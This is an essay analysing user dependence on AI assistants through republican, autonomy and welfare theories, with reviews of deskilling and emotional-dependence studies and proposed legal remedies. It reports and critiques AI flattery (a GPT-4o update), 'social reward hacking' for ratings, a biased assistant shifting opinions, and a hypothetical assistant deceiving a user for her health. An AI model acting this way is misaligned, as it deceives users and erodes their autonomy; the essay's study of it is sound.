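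Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations and moderate ones in roughly 1 in 8,500, which is odd, because on most scales the extreme cases are the rarest. Perhaps the researchers mainly picked out a small group of people with a distinctive way of talking. Some users were engaged in role play, and some cases came from code containing the comment "Problem solved, my master". When the researchers sorted 539 of the conversations, they found that users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor. The next most common pattern was users making Claude call *them* master, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. The instructions said to rate such cases as "none", and the researchers acknowledge the error.

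The scale does measure something important, since people who explicitly deferred to Claude were also more likely to show signs of having acted on a distortion. But how people talk is only loosely related to who has power over them. A defiant slave would score "none", and so would one who obeyed every order in silence. A man who calls a model on his own computer "Master" would score "severe", even though he can delete it whenever he likes. The scale also measures only the user's attitude to the assistant, so it misses the power of the company, which can rewrite the assistant but never appears in the conversation.

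### What happens to people's skills

The gardener got worse at pricing jobs in her head, which made it harder for her to do without an assistant. The best evidence on whether this is typical comes from experiments in which people use an AI and then lose access to it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

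Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They dropped people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that test by copying, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers did worst afterwards, at 65%, and those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without an AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't show that asking for hints protects anyone.

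The session took about fifteen minutes, and participants were paid the same however well they did. Someone who has just been given answers may not feel like doing fractions by hand, even if they still know how. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly warns that results like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

Studies have found that using AI can either harm or help learning. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but did not remove it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly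 faster. But in a 2026 trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, those who had used an assistant scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on supervised tests taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later.

The engineers had never used those tools before, so they had missed a chance to acquire a skill rather than lost one. That may matter just as much over a career, and there is some evidence from outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those on teams for elite contests. Perhaps contests that ban AI give people a reason to learn from it instead of copying, or perhaps they select people who would have done so anyway.

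Evidence that experts lose existing skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may turn into cancer. The only direct evidence in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

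A fall of that size could lead to deaths, but the study was not a randomised trial, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published criticisms of it. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of growths found per examination also didn't fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had become less skilled.

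A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, then returned to about their starting level when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

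This is reassuring, but less than it seems. Allowing for chance, the results are compatible with a fall among the experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Those doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase. A small study with six participants, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it.

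People who have just lost access to an AI often do somewhat worse than people who never had one, particularly if they used it to get answers. It is still uncertain whether this effect lasts or whether it occurs in experts.

Liu and colleagues took the AI away without warning, as a provider might. For a republican, the drop in people's scores therefore roughly indicates what a user would lose if a company did the same, whether the drop came from forgetfulness or annoyance. This is slightly different from what the researchers intended to measure. Because everyone in the experiment faced the same withdrawal, the results can't show who is exposed to one in ordinary life.

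### Emotional dependence

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues published a randomised trial of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, one of two studies described in *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and signs of problematic use.

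The clearest result was that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up worse on all of these measures, whichever version they had. The trial was randomised, but people decided for themselves how long to talk, so lonely people may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonelier. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) cites later research in which people who felt less connected to others went on to rely more on AI companions, and recommends testing for effects in both directions. Fang's trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Sharma and colleagues mention two later randomised trials that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being.

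In the Claude study, many users with moderate or severe dependence worried about reaching their message limit or losing a conversation. About a quarter had no working support from other people, because it was absent or they had rejected it. Such users would lose a lot by leaving. The study describes this as part of their circumstances, but doesn't cover what Anthropic may do to them or whether they could stop it.

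### Two users with the same score

Any study of overreliance would give the same score to Ana, a freelance bookkeeper who caught every mistake in the invented table, and Dina, another bookkeeper with the same perfect record. Ana could switch to a rival assistant in an afternoon, and if her provider closed her account unfairly, an independent ombudsman could order the provider to reopen it. But only one assistant works well in Dina's language, her clients' records are all inside it, and her provider ignores complaints.

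Dina's good judgement makes her harder to mislead about her options, so the provider has less power to interfere by misrepresentation. But it can still double the price or close her account, however carefully she checks answers. Her score also applies only to the assistant as it is now. She may know from experience that it is reliable about tax and often wrong about dates, but an update could reverse that overnight, and for a while she would still trust its answers about tax.

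Ben accepted every mistake. If he used a model he had downloaded, his carelessness would give nobody power over him, but if he used Dina's assistant, it would give the provider more power over him. So overreliance can make domination worse, even though neither implies the other.

Methods for reducing overreliance have a similar limit. A pause that makes people think before they accept advice may work very well, but the company that added it can remove it next month because users find it annoying.

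### How one might measure domination

A few researchers have moved in this direction. *Beyond Feeling Better* proposes tracking whether people still own their decisions and whether they can get help from other people. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) separates relying on an assistant appropriately from giving it authority, and notes that someone can have the final say over whether to use an AI's draft without controlling what the AI does. Both papers are about the relationship between the user and the assistant. Unless a source is named, the measures below are inferences from the republican conditions, and none of these researchers proposes them.

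How hard it is to switch assistants is probably the easiest thing to measure. Researchers could pay people to use the best rival for a month, record the hours they spend moving and the work that goes wrong, and ask how much they would want to be paid to keep using it. A separate group could go without any assistant, since the gardener would find that much harder than changing companies.

A study could compare the notice users get before a change with the time they need to find an alternative. The fifteen days that OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users may be plenty for someone who can switch in an hour, but almost useless to someone who needs three months to arrange other help. The study should also count changes made without notice, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter people.

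The success rate of appeals has the same fault as the acceptance rate, since a company that grants 90% of appeals might be granting the wrong ones. Researchers could submit some complaints they know are justified and some they know are not, then draw up a table like the one for Ana, Ben and Cal. They would also have to find people who never appealed, such as the nearly blind man, who is missing from complaint records because he pays for something he didn't order rather than risk losing his account. To detect people like him, researchers could promise a random half of users that disputing a charge cannot affect their account, and see whether more of them dispute one than in the other half. If so, fear of losing their accounts had kept some users in the other half from disputing charges.

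Whether users detect altered behaviour is harder to study ethically, because researchers must alter an assistant without saying when. Participants could agree in advance to an unspecified change at some point in the year. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest introducing deliberate errors to see whether people's reliance matches the assistant's accuracy. A study of domination would instead change the assistant's policy, such as by making it slightly favour one shop, and record how long the change lasted before anyone noticed. If each user had a 5% chance of noticing in any week, about 60% would still be unaware after ten weeks. But among a thousand users who could talk to each other, someone would notice in the first few days and might warn the rest, so the study should also test changes aimed at one person.

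Like a kindly master, a company might do well on all of these measures only because its present managers are decent people. Researchers can't tell whether this is so by watching users. They would have to read the contracts and the law to find out who can overrule the company, then check whether anyone ever has. Cases in which a company had to reverse a decision it wanted to keep would be better evidence than any survey, although a company that expects to lose may give way before there is a case to record.

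## How autonomy-based and welfare-based accounts judge the same cases

Suppose a company's contracts showed that nobody could overrule it, but its users were thriving and thinking for themselves. A critic might ask what there was to object to. Much of the writing on AI assistants is about whether users govern their own lives or how well those lives go. Supporters of autonomy and welfare theories try to answer these questions, although they disagree among themselves almost as much as they disagree with republicans.

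### Whose motives they are

Many theories of autonomy look at how a person's motives fit together. In the best known, Harry Frankfurt asks whether she wants to have the desire that moves her. Gary Watson asks whether she thinks the action is worth doing, and Michael Bratman whether it fits her longer-term plans. On these endorsement theories, an addict who hates her craving fails to govern herself when she gives in to it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on the same theories, an addict who doesn't object to her craving does govern herself, even if she couldn't resist it.

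On a strict theory of this kind, it doesn't matter where a person's outlook came from. If an assistant gradually talked a man out of caring about his friends, and he now endorses his solitude, he is autonomous. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. Some say autonomy requires the ability to recognise and respond to good reasons for acting differently. Others, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, require the ability to examine and revise one's own attitudes. If someone's education destroyed that ability, her educators would in effect govern her, whatever she endorsed.

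People can be autonomous without deciding everything alone. Someone who follows her doctor's advice is still acting on her own judgement that she should follow it.

### When subjection is a loss of autonomy

Thomas Hill imagined a Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and forms hardly any wishes of her own. She seems wholehearted about this, so Frankfurt's theory apparently counts her as autonomous. Many feminist philosophers think this verdict must be wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* shows that they disagree about why. Hill thinks she fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Andrea Westlund would ask whether she is prepared to answer to other people for the way she lives. On Westlund's view, a woman can accept a subordinate role autonomously if she takes critics' questions seriously,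 even when they don't persuade her.

Marina Oshana holds that the wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. Oshana (2006) argues that having command over one's life requires actual power over its important choices, as well as command over one's motives. A feudal serf lacked that power however contented he was, and a newly released prisoner has it even if he would rather go back to jail.

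Oshana's theory is close to republicanism because it implies that a slave lacks autonomy even if the master is kind and the slave's values are firm. But outside conditions can also destroy autonomy when no one is to blame for them. Joseph Raz imagines a woman on a desert island who is hunted day and night by a wild animal. She has too few options to be autonomous, even though nobody dominates her.

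Critics worry that theories like Oshana's invite paternalism. If living under someone's power makes a woman less autonomous whatever she thinks of it, other people may feel entitled to overrule her choices. Diana Meyers adds that some people flourish by resisting oppression and seem to govern themselves very well. Khader (2020) observes that some philosophers treat a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others treat the same person as a central example of its loss. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, replies that these theories oppose the power relations that paternalism needs. Humphries also argues that if the theories imply many of us are less autonomous than we thought, the fault lies with the world and not with the theories.

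Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the two sides are describing different parts of autonomy, which include having the opportunity to direct your life, having the skills to do so, and regarding yourself as entitled to do so. An assistant's user could easily have either the opportunity or the skills but not both.

### Autonomy with an AI to help

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) apply these ideas to people who make decisions with AI support. They ask whether people remain competent to decide and whether their values are still authentically their own. Someone can lose autonomy in one area, such as medical diagnosis, while keeping it everywhere else.

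Competence includes knowing when to doubt your tools. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. AI systems often give no such warning, so a user may feel confident just when she should be checking. Buijsman and colleagues suggest designing systems to warn users, for instance when a case is unlike those the system learned from. They also suggest giving people work of their own instead of asking them to correct the AI. In one breast cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI each examined the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This arrangement found more cancers than a pair of radiologists did, and the radiologist got as much practice as before.

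Losing a skill is not always bad. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may not mind if she writes better code with an AI. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control of their decisions and values. They hold that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an assistant biased for or against it. People tended to adopt the bias in their writing and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it didn't. The experiment shows a shift in opinion after a single session, so it takes some extrapolation to conclude that an assistant could lastingly change someone's values.

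Over months or years, it may be hard to say which values an assistant should serve. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that designers usually treat a user's goals as fixed and try to make the AI pursue them. But attachment to an assistant may change what a user wants and lead them to judge its behaviour more kindly. Socioaffective alignment means making an AI serve people's goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

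When that fails, the result may be what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to get what its training rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. A blogger who fell in love with a chatbot said it felt like having his mind hacked, though he had known from the start what he was talking to. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against an enemy. Pettit's account is least helpful in that situation, since he counts only interference that is done knowingly.

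Kirk and colleagues want designers to consider a user's needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others. These needs can conflict with what she wants now. An assistant might refuse to finish a student's essay so that she learns to write, or comfort a lonely man so well that he stops calling his friends. Their proposal therefore concerns welfare as much as autonomy, and it leaves open who should decide when a user's long-term good outweighs her present wishes.

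### What makes a life go well

Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. Preference theorists think it is getting what you want, or what you would want if you were well informed. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A man who spends every evening with a flattering AI companion may do well by the first two standards, but he is probably missing something by the third, because he has few friends and a false picture of himself.

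People who learn to want less are a problem for preference theories. Jon Elster's example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. Martha Nussbaum describes poor women in India who stay with violent husbands, including one who saw the violence as painful but part of a woman's lot. If such a woman has stopped wanting anything better, a simple preference theory may imply that she is doing well. Berlin's contented prisoner raises the same problem.

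London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to avoid this by looking at what people are able to do and be. They build on the "capability approach" of Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, and express it in a formula:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is the life a person lives, x is her resources, s is her society and c is her characteristics, such as her eyesight and her ability to read. The function f is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of lives she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her.

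London and Heidari require two things of anyone who changes the set of lives a person can reach. The set must still include a life in which she has at least a minimum of certain basic capabilities, drawn from Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. And for each of the best lives she could reach before, she must still be able to reach one that is at least as good by her own considered values.

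Irene cares about her choir and her family abroad. Suppose we score the lives open to her on each, and the best are one with 8 for choir and 5 for family and another with 6 for choir and 7 for family. Neither is better on both counts, so she may reasonably choose either. The company that runs her assistant then improves its musical features and drops the translation she needs to write to her family, so the best life left to her has 9 for choir and 5 for family. Her highest total has risen from 13 to 14, but she can no longer have a life with at least 6 for choir and 7 for family. Under London and Heidari's second condition, the company has wronged her, because they don't assume that more singing can make up for less family. The condition also seems too strict, since it could imply that a shop wrongs a customer by closing when its owner retires.

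London and Heidari distinguish trivial benefits from real assistance, which either strengthens a person's basic capabilities or advances her considered plans. They call domination "the antithesis of assistance", because a dominator gets people to serve the dominator's goals regardless of their own. But their two conditions apply only to changes. Before the company dropped the translation, its power to do so had not taken away any life that Irene could lead, so it had apparently satisfied both conditions.

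### Interfering for someone's own good

London and Heidari borrow an example of justified paternalism from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A woman who wants to go uptown is so distracted by talking with a friend on the subway platform that she steps onto a downtown train, and her friend drags her off. His action is justified because he knows where she wants to go, she has overlooked a fact that would change her mind, there is no time to tell her, and being grabbed by the arm is not much worse than going the wrong way. London and Heidari require all four conditions, which an assistant will rarely meet, since it can usually tell the user what she has overlooked.

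A hedonist has no objection in principle to overruling people who would be happier as a result, though she may doubt that others know what will make a person happy. A preference theorist can approve of the friend because he acts on what the passenger really wanted. An objective-list theorist might go further and overrule even someone's considered wishes, unless her list gives enough weight to making one's own choices to rule that out.

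Endorsement theorists can also approve of the friend, because he helps the passenger do what she meant to do. They would object if he dragged her off because he thought uptown was better for her. Oshana would worry more about a friend who could direct where she went every day.

For a republican, it matters who controls the interference. In one of London and Heidari's examples, a woman installs software while sober to stop herself sending messages when drunk. The software interferes on her instructions, as Bob does when he keeps the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard, and it doesn't dominate her if only she can change the settings. By contrast, *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* recalls that Torvald in *A Doll's House* forbids Nora to eat macaroons. The ban hardly matters and may even be good for her, but republicans object that a husband who can ban macaroons on his own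 say-so can also ban more important things. They can agree with Luck that a benevolent overseer might sometimes do good and still deny that the people under it are free.

### Four users

The first of four invented cases is a version of Irene's story in which the company never drops the translation. She uses the assistant to run her choir, write to her family and keep track of her pills, and she is happy and as sharp as ever. No rival would suit her nearly as well. The company can change or withdraw the assistant at will, but never harms her.

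Joel runs a downloaded model on his own computer, and nobody else can change it. For years he has asked it to settle every argument and make every choice, and without it he can no longer tell a good reason from a bad one.

The company that provides Lena's AI assistant has instructed it to improve users' health without telling them. The assistant exaggerates bus delays so that she walks to work, and describes fattier recipes as fiddly. Her blood pressure falls, and she never finds out why.

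Farida follows an AI adviser on every major decision, including which job to take and whether to marry. She has checked its record and understands the choice she is making. She can challenge its recommendations before an independent panel that can make the provider correct the adviser, and she could switch to an equally good one in an afternoon.

| User | Non-domination | Autonomy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
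| Irene | Dominated, though nobody interferes | Autonomous on endorsement theories; perhaps not on Oshana's | Good, apart from the risk |
| Joel | Not dominated | Has lost competence, which most theories count against him | Perhaps good in pleasure and preferences; worse on most objective lists |
| Lena | Dominated, and the provider interferes | Most theories object; a strict endorsement theory may not | Healthier; preference theories depend on what she would want if informed |
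| Farida | Not dominated | Theories disagree | Probably good, though some objective lists count a loss |

The cases of Irene and Joel show most clearly that the standards differ. A republican objects to Irene's situation and not to Joel's, while an endorsement theorist who also cares about competence would do the reverse. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, quotes Pettit's 1997 view that people can escape domination without mastering themselves, but can hardly achieve meaningful self-mastery while dominated. Joel's case supports the first claim. Irene's casts doubt on the second, because she seems to govern herself very well. Pettit could reply that she does so only with the provider's permission, but that looks like an objection about her freedom, not her self-mastery.

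Republican theory doesn't account for Joel's case, which may seem a serious weakness. Republicans could point out that if his computer broke, he would have to rely on whoever was nearby, and that person would have great power over him. This danger is real, but it concerns only future domination, and Joel has already lost something. Republicans should admit that his loss is serious and that their theory doesn't explain it.

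Joel's case is harder for welfare theorists than it looks. In London and Heidari's formula, he has replaced one of his own characteristics, c, with a resource, x. While the computer works, he may be able to live any of the lives he could before. London and Heidari note that relying on a system for something so important makes its faults more dangerous, but that is again a point about risk. If the computer never breaks, he is worse off only if exercising judgement is good in itself. That is plausible when he is deciding whether to forgive his brother, but much less so when he is doing his tax return.

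Nearly everyone objects to what happened to Lena, but for different reasons. Republicans say that the provider misrepresented her options and that she had no control over this. Autonomy theorists who care about reasoning say that the provider influenced her reasoning without her knowledge. A strict endorsement theorist could find nothing wrong if Lena has always wanted to walk more and is pleased that she does. Welfare theorists have more difficulty objecting, because she is better off. London and Heidari would still object, because the assistant had plenty of time to tell her about her blood pressure and let her decide. If she would have taken the bus even after hearing the facts, she may be worse off on a preference theory, but she is still better off on an objective list theory that gives enough weight to health.

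Small changes to Lena's case affect these objections differently. Suppose she had asked the assistant to trick her into walking, and could cancel the arrangement whenever she liked. Most of the republican and autonomy theorists' objections would then disappear. If the provider had instead told her openly that it would go on exaggerating delays whether she liked it or not, she could reason better because she could allow for the exaggeration, but she would still be subject to a policy she couldn't change.

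Farida defers as much as the Deferential Wife does, but republicans do not object. Pettit notes that a free person may have good reasons to defer to someone that are unconnected with that person's power, such as wanting their affection. Farida defers because of the adviser's record. An endorsement theorist would probably call her autonomous, and so might Westlund, since she can explain to a critic why she trusts the adviser. Oshana might agree, because Farida can still refuse its advice. But Hill might ask whether someone who never trusts her own judgement fully respects herself, and a theorist who cares about skills would worry that in ten years she will be like Joel.

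That worry is reasonable, and Farida should keep some practice at deciding for herself, because losing autonomy would make her easier to dominate. If she could no longer judge the adviser's record, she could not tell when to challenge the adviser, and the panel would protect her only as far as other people used it.

### Whether unchecked power matters only as a risk to welfare

Someone who cares only about welfare can try to explain away Irene's complaint. If the provider never harms her and she never worries about it, her life goes as well as it would have under the strictest controls. On this view, the provider's power was wrong only because it might have made her worse off. This extends the probability objection from freedom to everything that matters about power.

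One way to test the argument is to remove the risk to Irene's welfare while leaving the provider's power over her in place. Suppose she has an insurance policy that, if the provider withdraws the assistant, will pay for a different life that is exactly as good for her, with less singing and more travel. Her welfare no longer depends on what the provider does, but the provider can still decide whether she goes on running her choir. A republican would say she still has a complaint.

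I agree that a slave would still be a slave if the law made his master compensate him in full for every whipping. He would still have a complaint if he only had to ask before leaving the house and was paid generously for the trouble, so the complaint doesn't depend on money failing to make up for a whipping. The complaint is much weaker in Irene's case, which suggests that welfare explains much of what worries people about assistants, though it doesn't explain what was wrong with slavery.

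A welfare theorist could put independence from other people's power on the objective list. Nussbaum's "control over one's environment" already comes close to this, and a capability theorist might say that Irene lacks it as long as the provider can do as it likes. This doesn't make non-domination redundant, because a theorist who adds it to the list accepts that unchecked power is bad even when it causes no further harm, and counts such power as one of the things that make a life go worse. A hedonist can't agree, because power that nobody notices has no effect on how anyone feels.

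The welfare theorist has a stronger case about priorities. If a government could regulate only Irene's provider or the nearly blind man's, it should choose his, because he stands to lose more than she does.

### Whether it matters only as a threat to autonomy

Another argument against unchecked power is that it can damage people's ability to govern themselves. Paul Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the science he appeals to, so she loses confidence in herself, although she can still reason perfectly well. An assistant that kept telling a user she was overreacting might undermine her confidence in the same way, and a provider that nobody checks could let this happen.

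That is a good reason to fear unchecked power, but only when the power affects the person. Irene's provider has left her judgement and confidence alone, so this version of the argument has the same gap as the argument from welfare. One could test it in the same way, by imagining a woman whose confidence nothing could shake and who would still be dominated by a slaveholder. Meyers's rebels, who flourish by defying the people in power, are real examples of something similar.

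Oshana's theory avoids this gap. If autonomy requires actual power over the important parts of one's life, Irene lacks some autonomy whenever the provider could take those parts away. Non-domination might then seem redundant, because autonomy already includes it. How much autonomy Irene lacks would depend on how much of her life relies on the assistant, since Oshana's theory concerns a person's whole life, not single choices.

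I think this is the best of the redundancy arguments, but it mostly renames the problem. Oshana objects to Irene's situation for nearly the same reason as Pettit, which is that an important part of her life continues only because someone else allows it. Keeping autonomy and non-domination separate also has advantages. Raz's woman on the island and a user with a cruel provider both lack autonomy, but only the user has someone to complain about. And if we say that Irene is dominated but governs herself well, nobody can use her situation as an excuse to discount her opinion of it, which matters if she is to have a say in how the provider treats her.

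*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) offers a third way to do without a separate republican idea of freedom. On this view, domination may leave someone with as much freedom from interference as before, but it makes that freedom less valuable. Irene would be as free to run her choir as anyone else, but her freedom would be worth less because she has it on worse terms. This view fits her case rather well, and a republican could accept most of it because it still treats the provider's unused power as bad for her. The two sides would still disagree about whether to call her unfree.

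### The reply about status

Republicans can say that a person's status is still at stake when her welfare and judgement are safe. In Rome, the words for a free person and a slave described their status in relation to others, and being happy or wise did not raise a slave's status. Pettit quotes Cicero as saying of liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". On this view, a kind master wrongs the slave because the slave has to live as an inferior.

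This reply defeats both redundancy arguments in the case of slavery because it explains why neither full compensation nor great self-assurance would satisfy the slave.

The republican case against domination may not be a defence of freedom. *What Is the Point of Nondomination?* argues that people should be protected from domination to give them the civic status of equals. This view keeps the republican claims that goodwill is not enough and that people need suitable laws, and it avoids the objection that nobody could ever be free of all domination. McBride likewise thinks that non-domination relies so heavily on equal respect that freedom can hardly be its only value. If these arguments are right, republicans have found something that welfare and autonomy leave out, but they may be wrong to call it freedom.

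The reply is also weaker for users than for slaves. Irene has the same legal rights as the people who run the company, and they have no authority over her outside her use of the assistant. If they all treat her as an equal, it is a little strained to say that her status is low because they could spoil her choir. Kolodny would add that she can't be inferior to a company, only to particular people. The nearly blind man, who pays for things he didn't order rather than complain, has a better claim to be in a subordinate position. He has to behave like a subordinate to keep managing his own affairs, and he would have reason to do so even if everyone at the company were polite to him.

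Even a sound complaint about status doesn't always outweigh other considerations. If Irene could get a properly controlled assistant only by giving up one that worked twice as well, she might sensibly keep the one she has. She would be trading some standing for more time with her choir and family. People make similar trades when they take a well-paid job with a domineering boss.

But Irene will not often have to choose. An independent panel with the power to stop harmful changes would leave her pleasures, plans and judgement much as they are, though it might make her subscription slightly more expensive. A hedonist might think the money wasted if the company was harmless. Irene can't know that it is, and she could reasonably want the panel both for protection and because she would rather not depend on anyone's permission.

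## What would give users control

Irene's panel would protect her only if the company could not abolish it. If a company promises to obey a board of users but can close it as soon as a ruling proves expensive, the users depend on the company's goodwill even while the board is operating.

### What a remedy has to do

A provider has power over a user when it can change something at will and the user would lose a lot from the change. A remedy can reduce what users lose by leaving, bind the provider to rules it cannot waive, or give users contestation, an effective way to challenge a decision and have it changed.

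One way to test whether a measure is a real check on a company is to ask whether it would still protect users if someone who dislikes them bought the company. Pettit does not count a power-holder's self-restraint as a check unless it removes their ability to interfere, because they could otherwise abandon it. A company can occasionally restrain itself in this way. For example, once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a new owner cannot recall the copies.

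Lovett is more permissive. Suppose the company signs a one-year contract that limits what it may change, and the courts will enforce it. The company wrote every clause, but it can no longer ignore them, so by Lovett's standard its power is less arbitrary until the contract runs out. Pettit could agree that this is an improvement, but he would ask whether users have any control over the terms of next year's contract.

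### Taking your records with you

If the gardener could move her client notes to a rival in an hour, her provider would lose most of its power to overcharge her. The law already gives some people part of what she needs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and take it elsewhere. California gives its residents a similar right.

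The European right should cover most of what people type into an assistant. Regulators' guidance extends it to records of how someone used a service, but not to conclusions the company drew from those records. So the gardener could take her messages about a client, but perhaps not a note the assistant made after inferring that he pays late. The law also doesn't require a competing company to make good use of the file.

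Portability leaves the provider free to change the assistant in ways users won't notice. It doesn't help people whose employers chose their assistant. It also creates a risk, because a thief or a jealous husband could get hold of a file containing everything a user has confided. The provider can ask for proof of identity and impose a delay, but those precautions make it harder to leave.

Running a downloaded model goes further, since no provider can then alter it. Whoever trained the model still has influence, and may have built in a slant, and so does whoever looks after the computer. If the nearly blind man's nephew installs the model and fixes it when it breaks, the man now depends on his nephew. People who can't maintain a computer themselves could join a cooperative that runs a model for its members and lets them vote out the managers.

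The disadvantage is that nobody can repair downloaded copies remotely. A company that discovers its model encourages suicidal users can correct its own service within hours, but people who downloaded the model may never hear about the problem.

### Notice and old versions

A less demanding measure is to make providers warn users before a change. The EU's Digital Content Directive, which member states have applied since 2022, does this for many digital services. If a company wants to change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, the contract must permit the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company has to tell customers reasonably far in advance. They can also cancel free of charge within thirty days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The same rules cover many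 services for which people provide personal data instead of paying.

This is close to what GPT-4o's admirers wanted, but the company chooses between the two options. It can offer cancellation, which is little help to someone who objects to losing the model. The company also writes the contract that lists the valid reasons.

A right to keep the old version would give those users more control, but it would be expensive because providers would have to keep running models that hardly anyone uses. A provider could also still let the old version become slow or unreliable until people stopped using it. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring a model back, but users have no right to demand it.

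Compulsory notice can also delay repairs. When OpenAI found that an update had led GPT-4o to flatter people, it began restoring the old version the next day. If every change to the assistant's manner had required thirty days' notice, the flattery would have gone on for another month. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, but a company that decides for itself what counts as an emergency could use the exception for any change. It would be better to let the company act at once but require it to justify the change to an outside body within, say, two weeks, and to undo the change if that body is not convinced.

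Lange proposes three design principles for AI companions, two of which include notice to users. Under *commitment calibration*, a provider should not let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless the provider is willing to stand behind what that conveys. *Policy guardrails* separate the provider's commercial interests from its control over the companion. They include independent review of updates that affect established relationships, compulsory notice, and limits on making money from what users confide. Under *continuity assurance*, a provider that can't guarantee continuity should either stop implying it or offer help with the transition, a portable history, and advance notice of personality changes with a period in which users can opt out.

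Lange also wants providers of general assistants either to design the assistants to withdraw from companion-like relationships or to accept the duties that come with those relationships. Withdrawal may be hard on a person who has nobody else to talk to.

Lange says these principles can reduce the provider's power but not remove it. By republican standards, independent review reduces it most, provided the reviewers can block an update and the company can't dismiss them. Commitment calibration reduces it least, because a companion that warned people the company might change it would avoid raising false hopes but leave the company free to make the change.

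### Appeals and loyalty

Because he is afraid of losing his account, the nearly blind man pays for something he didn't order. He could safely dispute the charge if the provider had to give reasons for closing an account and an independent body could order it to reopen one. He would also need the account to keep working while the body considered his case, since a ruling in his favour two months later would not restore the hospital appointments he had missed.

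The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms some control. If they lose an account, they can complain to the company and then take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body cannot impose a binding decision, but users can still go to court. These provisions apply to platforms that publish what users post, so they may well not cover private conversations with an assistant.

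Even a strong right of appeal would not stop the provider from raising its prices or changing the assistant for everyone. Keeping accounts open during an appeal is also risky, because some belong to fraudsters or people planning violence. A provider could reduce that risk by suspending only the dangerous functions, so that the man could still pay his bills and renew his prescriptions.

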